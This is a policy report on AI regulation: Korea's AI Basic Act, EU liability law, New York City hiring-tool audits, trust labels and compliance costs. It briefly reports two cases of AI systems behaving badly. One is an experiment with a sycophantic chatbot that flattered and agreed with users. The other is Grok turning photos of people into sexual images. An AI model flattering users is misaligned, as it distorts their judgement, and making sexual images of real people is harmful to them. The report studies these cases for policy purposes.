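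| Foreign companies without a Korean office | Yearly revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or a daily average of 1 million Korean users | Appoint a representative in Korea |

Unlike the EU, South Korea bans no AI practices outright. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won a year. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year in which it will generally neither investigate nor fine anyone. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

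In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min calls the act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Min wrote about the September 2025 draft of the implementing decree, but most of the criticisms still apply. The government could have added to the statute's list of high-impact uses but chose not to. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers very few models. Under the draft, a company that used someone else's AI system needed no separate measures if the developer had met its own obligations. That avoids duplicate work, but the developer of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, cannot know how it will treat one employer's applicants.

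In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply with the law, partly because they could not tell what counted as high-impact AI. Small firms owe the same duties as large ones. These concerns suggest that the law affects behaviour even without a credible fine, since so many firms would not worry about a purely symbolic law.

The act has almost no deterrent effect on a large company, though. Lee gives the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The act would have required a label on these images but done nothing else for the people in them. A separate criminal law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them. Min likewise expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from Korea's data protection law, which has a strong enforcement agency. The AI Basic Act may matter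 more later, because the legal duties and the ministry's powers already exist and the legislature could raise the fine.

### What a victim can do after harm

All three countries rely on older laws to compensate people harmed by AI. Chatham House notes that negligence law already offers some remedies in principle, but finds that people whose rights an AI system has violated have no clear way to obtain them. Often, only the company that runs the system can see how it works.

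The EU has rewritten its product liability law with this problem in mind. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and states expressly that software, including AI, is a product. A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose an insulin pump with AI gives a man too high a dose:

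1. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand.
2. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, he has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

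The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but the directive still gives the man a realistic chance without requiring him to understand the software. It also weakens the argument that liability makes rules set in advance unnecessary, because he can rely on a breach of a safety rule only if the rule exists. The records that such rules require would also help him.

The directive does not help the rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in claims based on fault. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. The Commission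 withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators.

The applicant can still rely on equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. Once workers showed that women earned less on average across a large group, the employer had to justify the system. An opaque ranking tool resembles that pay system, but a single applicant has no such figures. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected candidate had no right to learn whom the employer had hired instead, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

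Liability therefore works tolerably well when the injury is obvious and the victim can identify the product. The man knows that he collapsed and which pump he was wearing, but the applicant knows only that she didn't get the job. Pi and Proctor (2025) argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that prevention needs effective redress to complement it. Prevention is just as necessary when harm is hidden, because most people in the applicant's position will never sue.

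A public agency can overcome some of this because it can demand documents before any victim has worked out what happened. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

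The FTC did this without a new AI law, which supports the case for relying on existing powers. However, the inquiries do not establish that either company broke the law, and the agency has limited power to punish. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can obtain an order forbidding the practice and then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

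## Whether mandated audits and self-assessments find what they should

New York City's Local Law 144 already has a record to judge, whereas Illinois will not require audits until 2028 and the EU's rules on hiring tools start in December 2027. Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and it covers the same kind of applicant-ranking tool that the EU classes as high-risk. The audit results are supposed to be public, so researchers have been able to check them.

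### What New York City requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies to employers that let an automated tool "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. A violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

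The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

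US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet it. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 for women satisfies the audit requirement by publishing that number, but may still be breaking discrimination law.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose 20 more people applied for the same job without stating their sex. The table shows how much they could change the result if the men's selection rate stays at 50%.

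| Who the 20 applicants were | Women the tool advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Ten women, all rejected, and ten men | 40 of 110 | 0.73 |
| 20 women, all rejected | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| 20 women, all advanced | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |

The published ratio of 0.80 could therefore hide a clear disadvantage for women or none at all.

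### Audits that nobody can find

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in the autumn of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

This may not be mass disobedience. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets the test. When the students found nothing, the employer might have had no such tool, considered its tool exempt, or still been looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report somewhere hard to find on its website or withheld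 a bad result.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that break it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The reports that the researchers did find were reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue, and losing a discrimination case may cost far more than a city fine.

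The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

The EU has avoided part of this problem by classifying tools as high-risk mainly according to their intended purpose, which is close to what Wright and colleagues recommend, and by requiring providers that claim an exemption to register the tool. Null compliance is less of a risk in Illinois because its law covers so few developers that a missing report would be easy to notice. California's new law on auditors, by contrast, lets clients keep their reports private, so outsiders may see only the favorable ones.

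### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex.

That figure is compatible with the nine low ratios in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the figure if even one is low. The figure is also weak evidence of discrimination, because an auditor who compares a dozen groups, some of them small, will sometimes get a ratio below 0.8 by chance.

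The missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. They found that 70% of the ratios could then be below 0.8, though they accept that this worst case is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%, which is still large for a test meant to reveal such gaps.

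The law lets auditors use test data instead of real applicants' records if an employer has too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, and in another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit could have found bias in the tool.

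Audits that use real data can also mislead. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. The median is also a poor cut-off for most employers. If a company interviews only the top 5% of candidates, an audit could show that many women score above the median without showing that hardly any reach an interview.

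Companies still advertised the results. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

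Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger civil rights protections, but they published their data and code so others can check the counts.

European providers will have to report how accurate their tools are for the groups employers will use them on, so they will run into the same gaps in the data. A new rule lets them process sensitive data to test for bias, but it does not require applicants to disclose a disability. Missing data matter less in Illinois, where auditors will check compliance with a safety framework, but those auditors could also accept a test that could not have found anything.

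### How well the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

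This is a count of problems, not companies, and the problems remain "potential" because nobody has fully investigated them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so this comparison could not show how many other companies should have done so.

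DCWP did not use the guidance it had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have. Complaints could not make up for this, because when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look for them. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so their employer would benefit from stricter enforcement.

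The city may now enforce the law more actively. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The research so far describes a law that officials barely enforced, so it cannot show what the law would achieve under a determined regulator.

The comptroller's finding matters for Europe because a national authority will often be the first outsider to examine a hiring tool's file. New York's officials had the audits but missed most of what a second reader noticed. An authority that lacks technical staff could easily miss as much in a provider's technical documentation.

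### A trial of self-certification

Local Law 144 at least requires an outsider to examine the tool, whereas the EU will let the provider of a hiring tool carry out its own assessment under Annex VI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a similar self-assessment of software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam.

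They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness. Nobody maintained the original software any longer, so they first built a close copy that they could test and change.

The copy chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. An earlier assessment based on documents had not flagged a reliability problem, but testing showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% it would assign to each emotion if it could not tell them apart. The researchers also found that the training images carried no information about race, sex or age, so nobody could have tested the model for fairness.

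The researchers then built a larger model, added images and labelled them by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the required minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The new model was right for 70% of female faces and 66% of male faces, and for nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American faces. They considered these gaps acceptable, and the model passed on both counts.

Some of the researchers' judgements were generous. The model was right for only 46% of people aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more images of old people and pointed out that this group was not the installation's main audience, though they added that other uses would require a solution. A company could make the same excuse for a hiring tool that works badly for disabled applicants. The researchers also treated the rise in confidence as an improvement, but a model that is 79% confident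 and 68% accurate is probably overconfident.

The trial fell well short of the legal procedure. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The researchers did not set up a quality management system, plan how to monitor the software after sale, or draw up an EU declaration of conformity. Until more harmonised standards are available, a company would still need a notified body to sell such a system.

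Self-assessment can evidently find serious faults if the assessors run real tests. But these assessors were researchers, for whom a fault was an interesting result, so the trial cannot show whether a company facing a launch date and pressure from investors would look as hard. The trial also gives Illinois a reason to want auditors who test models themselves, because the low confidence did not appear in the documents.

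### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their certification. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

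Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. They chose half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
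3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

The researchers also sent technicians to some of the other plants to check the ordinary audits, and found that 29% falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. False reports of compliance were 80% less common at the plants with the new rules. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors. Average pollution at the plants with the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

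All four changes were made together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. The researchers did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped, but they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than AI in one important respect, because a technician can return to the same chimney and take another reading, while two honest auditors could disagree about whether an AI developer has "substantially complied" with its framework.

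Even so, Gujarat's old system resembles the arrangements in Illinois, California and the EU's notified bodies. In each, the client chooses and pays the auditor, and the law relies on rules about competence and independence to keep the auditor honest. The trial shows that rules of this kind can fail badly, though it does not prove that AI auditors will lie. None of the three systems assigns auditors at random. California will require auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, which would help anyone repeating their work. New York's bias audits would suit random rechecks especially well, since a second auditor with the same records should get the same impact ratio.

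### What a notified body missed

Notified bodies have assessed other products for decades. Their best-known failure involved PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer. It filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and some 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

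Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. The manufacturer was by then insolvent. She argued that if TÜV had looked at the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that the company was not using approved silicone.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2017. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), explains that medical device law placed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that something might be wrong, and could otherwise meet the law's requirements without examining an implant.

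Under the court's ruling, national law determines when victims can claim compensation from a notified body. National courts had already disagreed about TÜV's liability in the PIP cases. A French commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, but the German courts that had heard such cases did not, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

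Annex VII of the AI Act requires more of notified bodies, which must examine the AI system's own documentation and, where necessary, test the system. A dishonest provider could still submit one model for assessment and sell another, much as PIP could show auditors a sound quality system while using the wrong silicone. Assessors would catch this in their periodic audits only if they compared the model on sale with the one they had approved.

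A single scandal cannot show how often notified bodies miss faults, and it has little bearing on hiring tools, because their providers will not normally deal with a notified body. It is more relevant to Illinois, where the auditor will also spend much of her time on a company's procedures and records. She would be unlikely to discover that a developer had invented its safety test results unless she reran some of the tests.

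## Whether labels and certificates lead people to trust the right systems

A certificate can do harm if it leads people to rely on a product that assessors barely examined. Checks often miss faults, so it matters how people respond when they learn that a system has passed one.

Suppose 100 employers consider two tools for ranking job applicants, one good and one bad, and without labels 60 would rely on each. If labels raise both figures to 80, trust has increased, but 20 more employers rely on the bad tool. If labels instead raise the good tool's figure to 80 and lower the bad tool's to 30, they have succeeded, even though average reliance has fallen from 60 to 55.

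To tell these two labels apart, researchers have to test them on good and bad systems and watch what people do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of software that classifies skin lesions, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often ask only for a general rating of trust and don't compare it with how well the system performs.

### Trustworthy, or acceptable in risk

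Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned unacceptable risks and required any risk that remained in a high-risk system to be acceptable. A system that passed its conformity assessment would count as trustworthy, and in most cases its developer would carry out that assessment.

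Deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which the proposal left mainly to technical experts. A developer might accept an error rate in fraud detection software that a family wrongly accused of welfare fraud would not. Laux and colleagues focus on public services, where people often cannot refuse to deal with the software.

They also object to labelling a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. In their view, an institution has to keep earning trust through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so no sharp line separates trustworthy systems from the rest. The label will also mean little to people who distrust the authorities behind it. Groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt a label that others accept.

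Defenders of the Act can reply that nobody expects the CE mark to guide people to the right systems by itself. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the law as an infrastructure of trust in which people divide the work of finding out what is reliable. A patient cannot examine a hospital's software, so she uses the mark as a shortcut while regulators oversee the process behind it. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

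This is a good answer to the objection about timing if regulators do their part, which New York's did not. It leaves open who should decide what is acceptable. The mark also won't help an employer choose between two lawful ranking tools, because every lawful high-risk system will carry it.

### Experiments on certificates

Some experiments have found that certificates raise trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 whose make-up matched the census. Participants rated their trust in AI, and their willingness to use it, for purposes ranging from music recommendations to hiring and medical diagnosis. Both ratings rose after they saw a certification label, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked.

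The survey asked the same people for ratings before and after they saw a label. This made its purpose fairly obvious, so some may have raised their ratings because they thought they should. The survey also could not show whether the label would have made a bad system equally attractive.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect of seals on trust in a preregistered online study. Seals were associated with higher trust only among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. The labelling authority's credibility was one of the strongest influences on their trust, though they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves.

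These findings point to a problem with the CE mark on hiring tools. A recruiter who trusts the mark because she trusts the EU is relying on the provider's judgement of its own tool, perhaps without knowing it.

This report relies on a vendor's summaries of two further experiments, so their details deserve some caution. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* reports that seals had no effect on trust among 436 people. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* describes 644 people who used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates at first made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects faded after they had used the system. An employer using AI to screen applicants may not get the same chance to learn, because it rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

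The theory of a "trust tipping point", as described by Fischer and colleagues, could explain why the results differ. It holds that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at either extreme. Customers may already trust a famous bank's software so much that a seal adds nothing, and a seal will not persuade them to trust a website that looks fraudulent.

The theory comes from research on website seals, and Wischnewski and colleagues used it to interpret their result. It still needs a direct test on AI, in which researchers put the same seal on systems of low, medium and high quality. If the theory is right, regulators should worry about bad systems that look respectable. Buyers can judge only how trustworthy a tool appears, so a biased tool with a polished sales demonstration could gain more from a seal than an obviously bad one.

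### A mathematical proof as a label

Formal verification can offer stronger evidence than an ordinary certificate because it proves mathematically that software has a particular property for every possible input. For example, it could prove that a robo-advisor, a program that gives investment advice, never recommends a high-risk portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk. Testing can check this for only a limited number of customers' answers.

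In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether formal verification affects what people say and do. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an advisor should invest. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisors: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI with a fictional certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, a formally verified AI, or a certified human.

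| Advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Verified AI | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a significant effect on trust in the AI or on how much money people gave it. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the verified advisor's higher median. But people tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could have changed the median a lot. The averages were also much closer together than the medians.

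Participants may have been careless because the money was imaginary. They also read unusually frank descriptions, which stated that certification did not ensure that the AI worked correctly and that verification did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Some participants may reasonably have taken these warnings seriously.

The proof made people feel they understood the advisor better, although the study explained verification only briefly. A label that gives people this feeling but little knowledge could make them overconfident.

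Participants were then told how their investment had done over five imaginary years. A random half heard that it had gained 10% a year, and the rest that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the researchers had named market conditions as one of the causes. Five years of good or bad luck in the market therefore affected trust much more than a mathematical proof did.

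### Labels that help people choose

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether labels lead people to the right systems. Participants judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems decide. They earned money for correct answers and learned after each round whether the answer was right.

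Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label for each. Every good system had a high accuracy score on its label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well on a benchmark and fail on new cases.

The value of such a label depends on how many bad systems are on the market. The table shows this calculation, using the numbers in the experiment's design, for a person who picks at random either from all ten systems or only from those with a high score.

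| Bad systems | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance of a right answer without labels | Chance of a right answer with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people answering alone would be right about 55% of the time. When six systems are bad, using AI is a poor choice without the label and a good one with it. When nine are bad, even a system with a high score is usually bad, so people should ignore the AI.

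Without labels, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. With accuracy labels, they mostly avoided the systems with low scores and earned considerably more, except where bad systems dominated. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Participants handed over no more decisions in total, but they made better choices about when to do so. A successful label should have this effect, which a survey of general trust could have missed.

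Another group could see both accuracy and data quality, which together identified every good system. The extra information helped them avoid the bad systems, but they still distrusted good ones. They handed over only about 58% of their decisions and so earned around 20% less than they could have.

Bad systems would be harder to recognise in a real market than in the experiment, because few products are wrong 85% of the time and nobody tells a recruiter after each decision whether it was right. The experiment still gives a reason to prefer scores to a mark that only shows a product has passed. For example, the accuracy figure in a hiring tool's instructions for use could help an employer choose between two tools that both carry the CE mark.

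### Labels on what AI writes

The labels that Article 50 requires on some AI-generated content show where the content came from, but readers may treat them as a judgement on whether it is true.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a random, nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults. About half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article, along with an "AI" icon. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

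The articles were otherwise identical, so readers marked down the same facts because of their supposed author. The label gave no information about errors, though marking the articles down would be reasonable if AI articles contained more of them. The effect may shrink as AI becomes more familiar. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2024, and the loss of perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

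Because everyone read similar material, the experiment could not test whether labels help people tell true content from false. Wang and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Labels can also make unlabelled falsehoods look more credible if readers assume that a person wrote and checked them.

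Mislabelling would add to the problem. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, found that people's trust in labels was fragile when platforms mislabelled content. China's platforms have already made such mistakes.

Some labels warn about a specific fault instead of stating origin. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. One group saw no label. The others read on a label that the chatbot was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and how this could affect them.

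The plain AI notice, which resembles what the EU requires of chatbots, made no detectable difference. The stronger warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to be of interest. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed participants.

### Whether regulation would raise trust

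Many people want governments to regulate AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.9 for government regulation that slows AI development and 4.7 for banning AI smarter than humans. People who saw AI as more dangerous were much more likely to favour both.

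Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more wanted less regulation. They also found that trust in government went with wanting more regulation, but only after they adjusted for other attitudes. Without this adjustment, trust in government had either almost no link or a negative link with support for slowing AI, depending on the measure, probably because people who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and their products.

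None of this shows that a law would make people trust AI. Someone who wants strict rules because AI frightens her may be just as frightened once the rules exist. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys, and concludes that trust depends heavily on institutions and context. A patient may trust diagnostic software partly because she trusts the health service, so the same rule could reassure people in one country but not in another.

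Regulation can reduce trust. Laux and colleagues cite a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were meant to show that scientists deserved trust, but they seem to have made the public more suspicious. A loss of trust is sometimes justified. If published audits showed that many hiring tools were biased, applicants should trust them less.

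People's stated trust in a system is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who considered human teaching assistants more competent than AI but relied more on the AI, because it was easier to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously, without the social discomfort of asking a person. A survey of trust would have recorded their low trust in AI but missed their dependence on it. Even accurate measures of both would not show whether the students were right to rely on the AI, which depends on how often its answers were correct.

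## What the rules cost and whether they help innovation

Suppose a start-up with ten employees wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Critics of the AI Act expect compliance costs to delay the product or push the founders into building something the Act doesn't regulate, while a large competitor spreads the same costs over many products. Supporters expect the founders to gain, because employers hesitate to buy hiring software from an unknown company and might hesitate less if every seller had to meet the same requirements. They also expect a firm that tests its tool properly to stop losing customers to cheaper rivals that skip the tests.

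Both effects could occur, so researchers would have to measure which is larger. A good test would compare similar products that the law treats differently. Software that ranks job applicants will be high-risk in the EU from December 2027, but software that only schedules their interviews will not. If compliance costs deter small firms, fewer of them should launch ranking tools after that date, with no matching fall in scheduling tools or in ranking tools sold only in the United States. If clear rules help, employers should buy more ranking tools, and sales should shift towards those with better test results. Researchers would also have to find out how good the unlaunched tools would have been, because the law is meant to keep biased products off the market.

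Until someone can run that test, the evidence consists mostly of cost forecasts from 2021 and studies of how companies behaved before the main rules applied.

### Where the cost estimates come from

Most of the figures that people still quote come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission. The study assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated how long the tasks involved in each requirement would take, priced staff time at €32 an hour, and added expenses such as security tests. The total came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

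The Commission used the study for its own impact assessment but arrived at a much lower figure.

| Requirement | Renda and colleagues | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted it |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted it |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted it |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Treated it as a cost to the user |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Left it out for companies that follow normal business practice |
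| Total | €29,277 | About €10,000, reduced to €6,000–7,000 |

The Commission explains these steps in the full assessment, which the Council of the EU has published. A company has to make sure its product works whether or not a law requires it, so the Commission did not count that work as a cost of the Act. It then deducted another third because companies would do some of the remaining work anyway. Renda and colleagues had made a similar deduction, but theirs reduced the cost only to €18,629.

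The Commission's reasoning works for faults that customers notice, but not for wrongful rejections. Employers rarely notice those, so a legal duty to look for them would be an extra cost. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn readers to treat the study and the Commission's assessment as separate sources, because the Commission deliberately left out some of the study's costs.

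Both estimates are also old. Renda and colleagues worked from the five requirements in a Commission policy paper, before the Act was fully drafted, and excluded the cost of outside legal advice. Most of the experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

The largest cost is the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system needs. Renda and colleagues put it at €193,000–330,000 to set up, including the assessment of one product, plus €71,400 a year. These numbers come mainly from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. His estimates were for a company with 100 employees that had no such system and wanted to launch one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered his estimates the most realistic.

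About €68,000–105,000 of the initial cost pays for outside audits and reviews, which the provider of a hiring tool does not need because it assesses its own tool. But the Commission left quality systems out of its estimate of the cost per AI system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said most AI companies already had quality systems and that counting them would be "misleading". The full assessment makes this argument only for companies whose products already undergo third-party checks and for sellers of biometric identification, and the start-up with the ranking tool is in neither group.

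### A small firm and a large one

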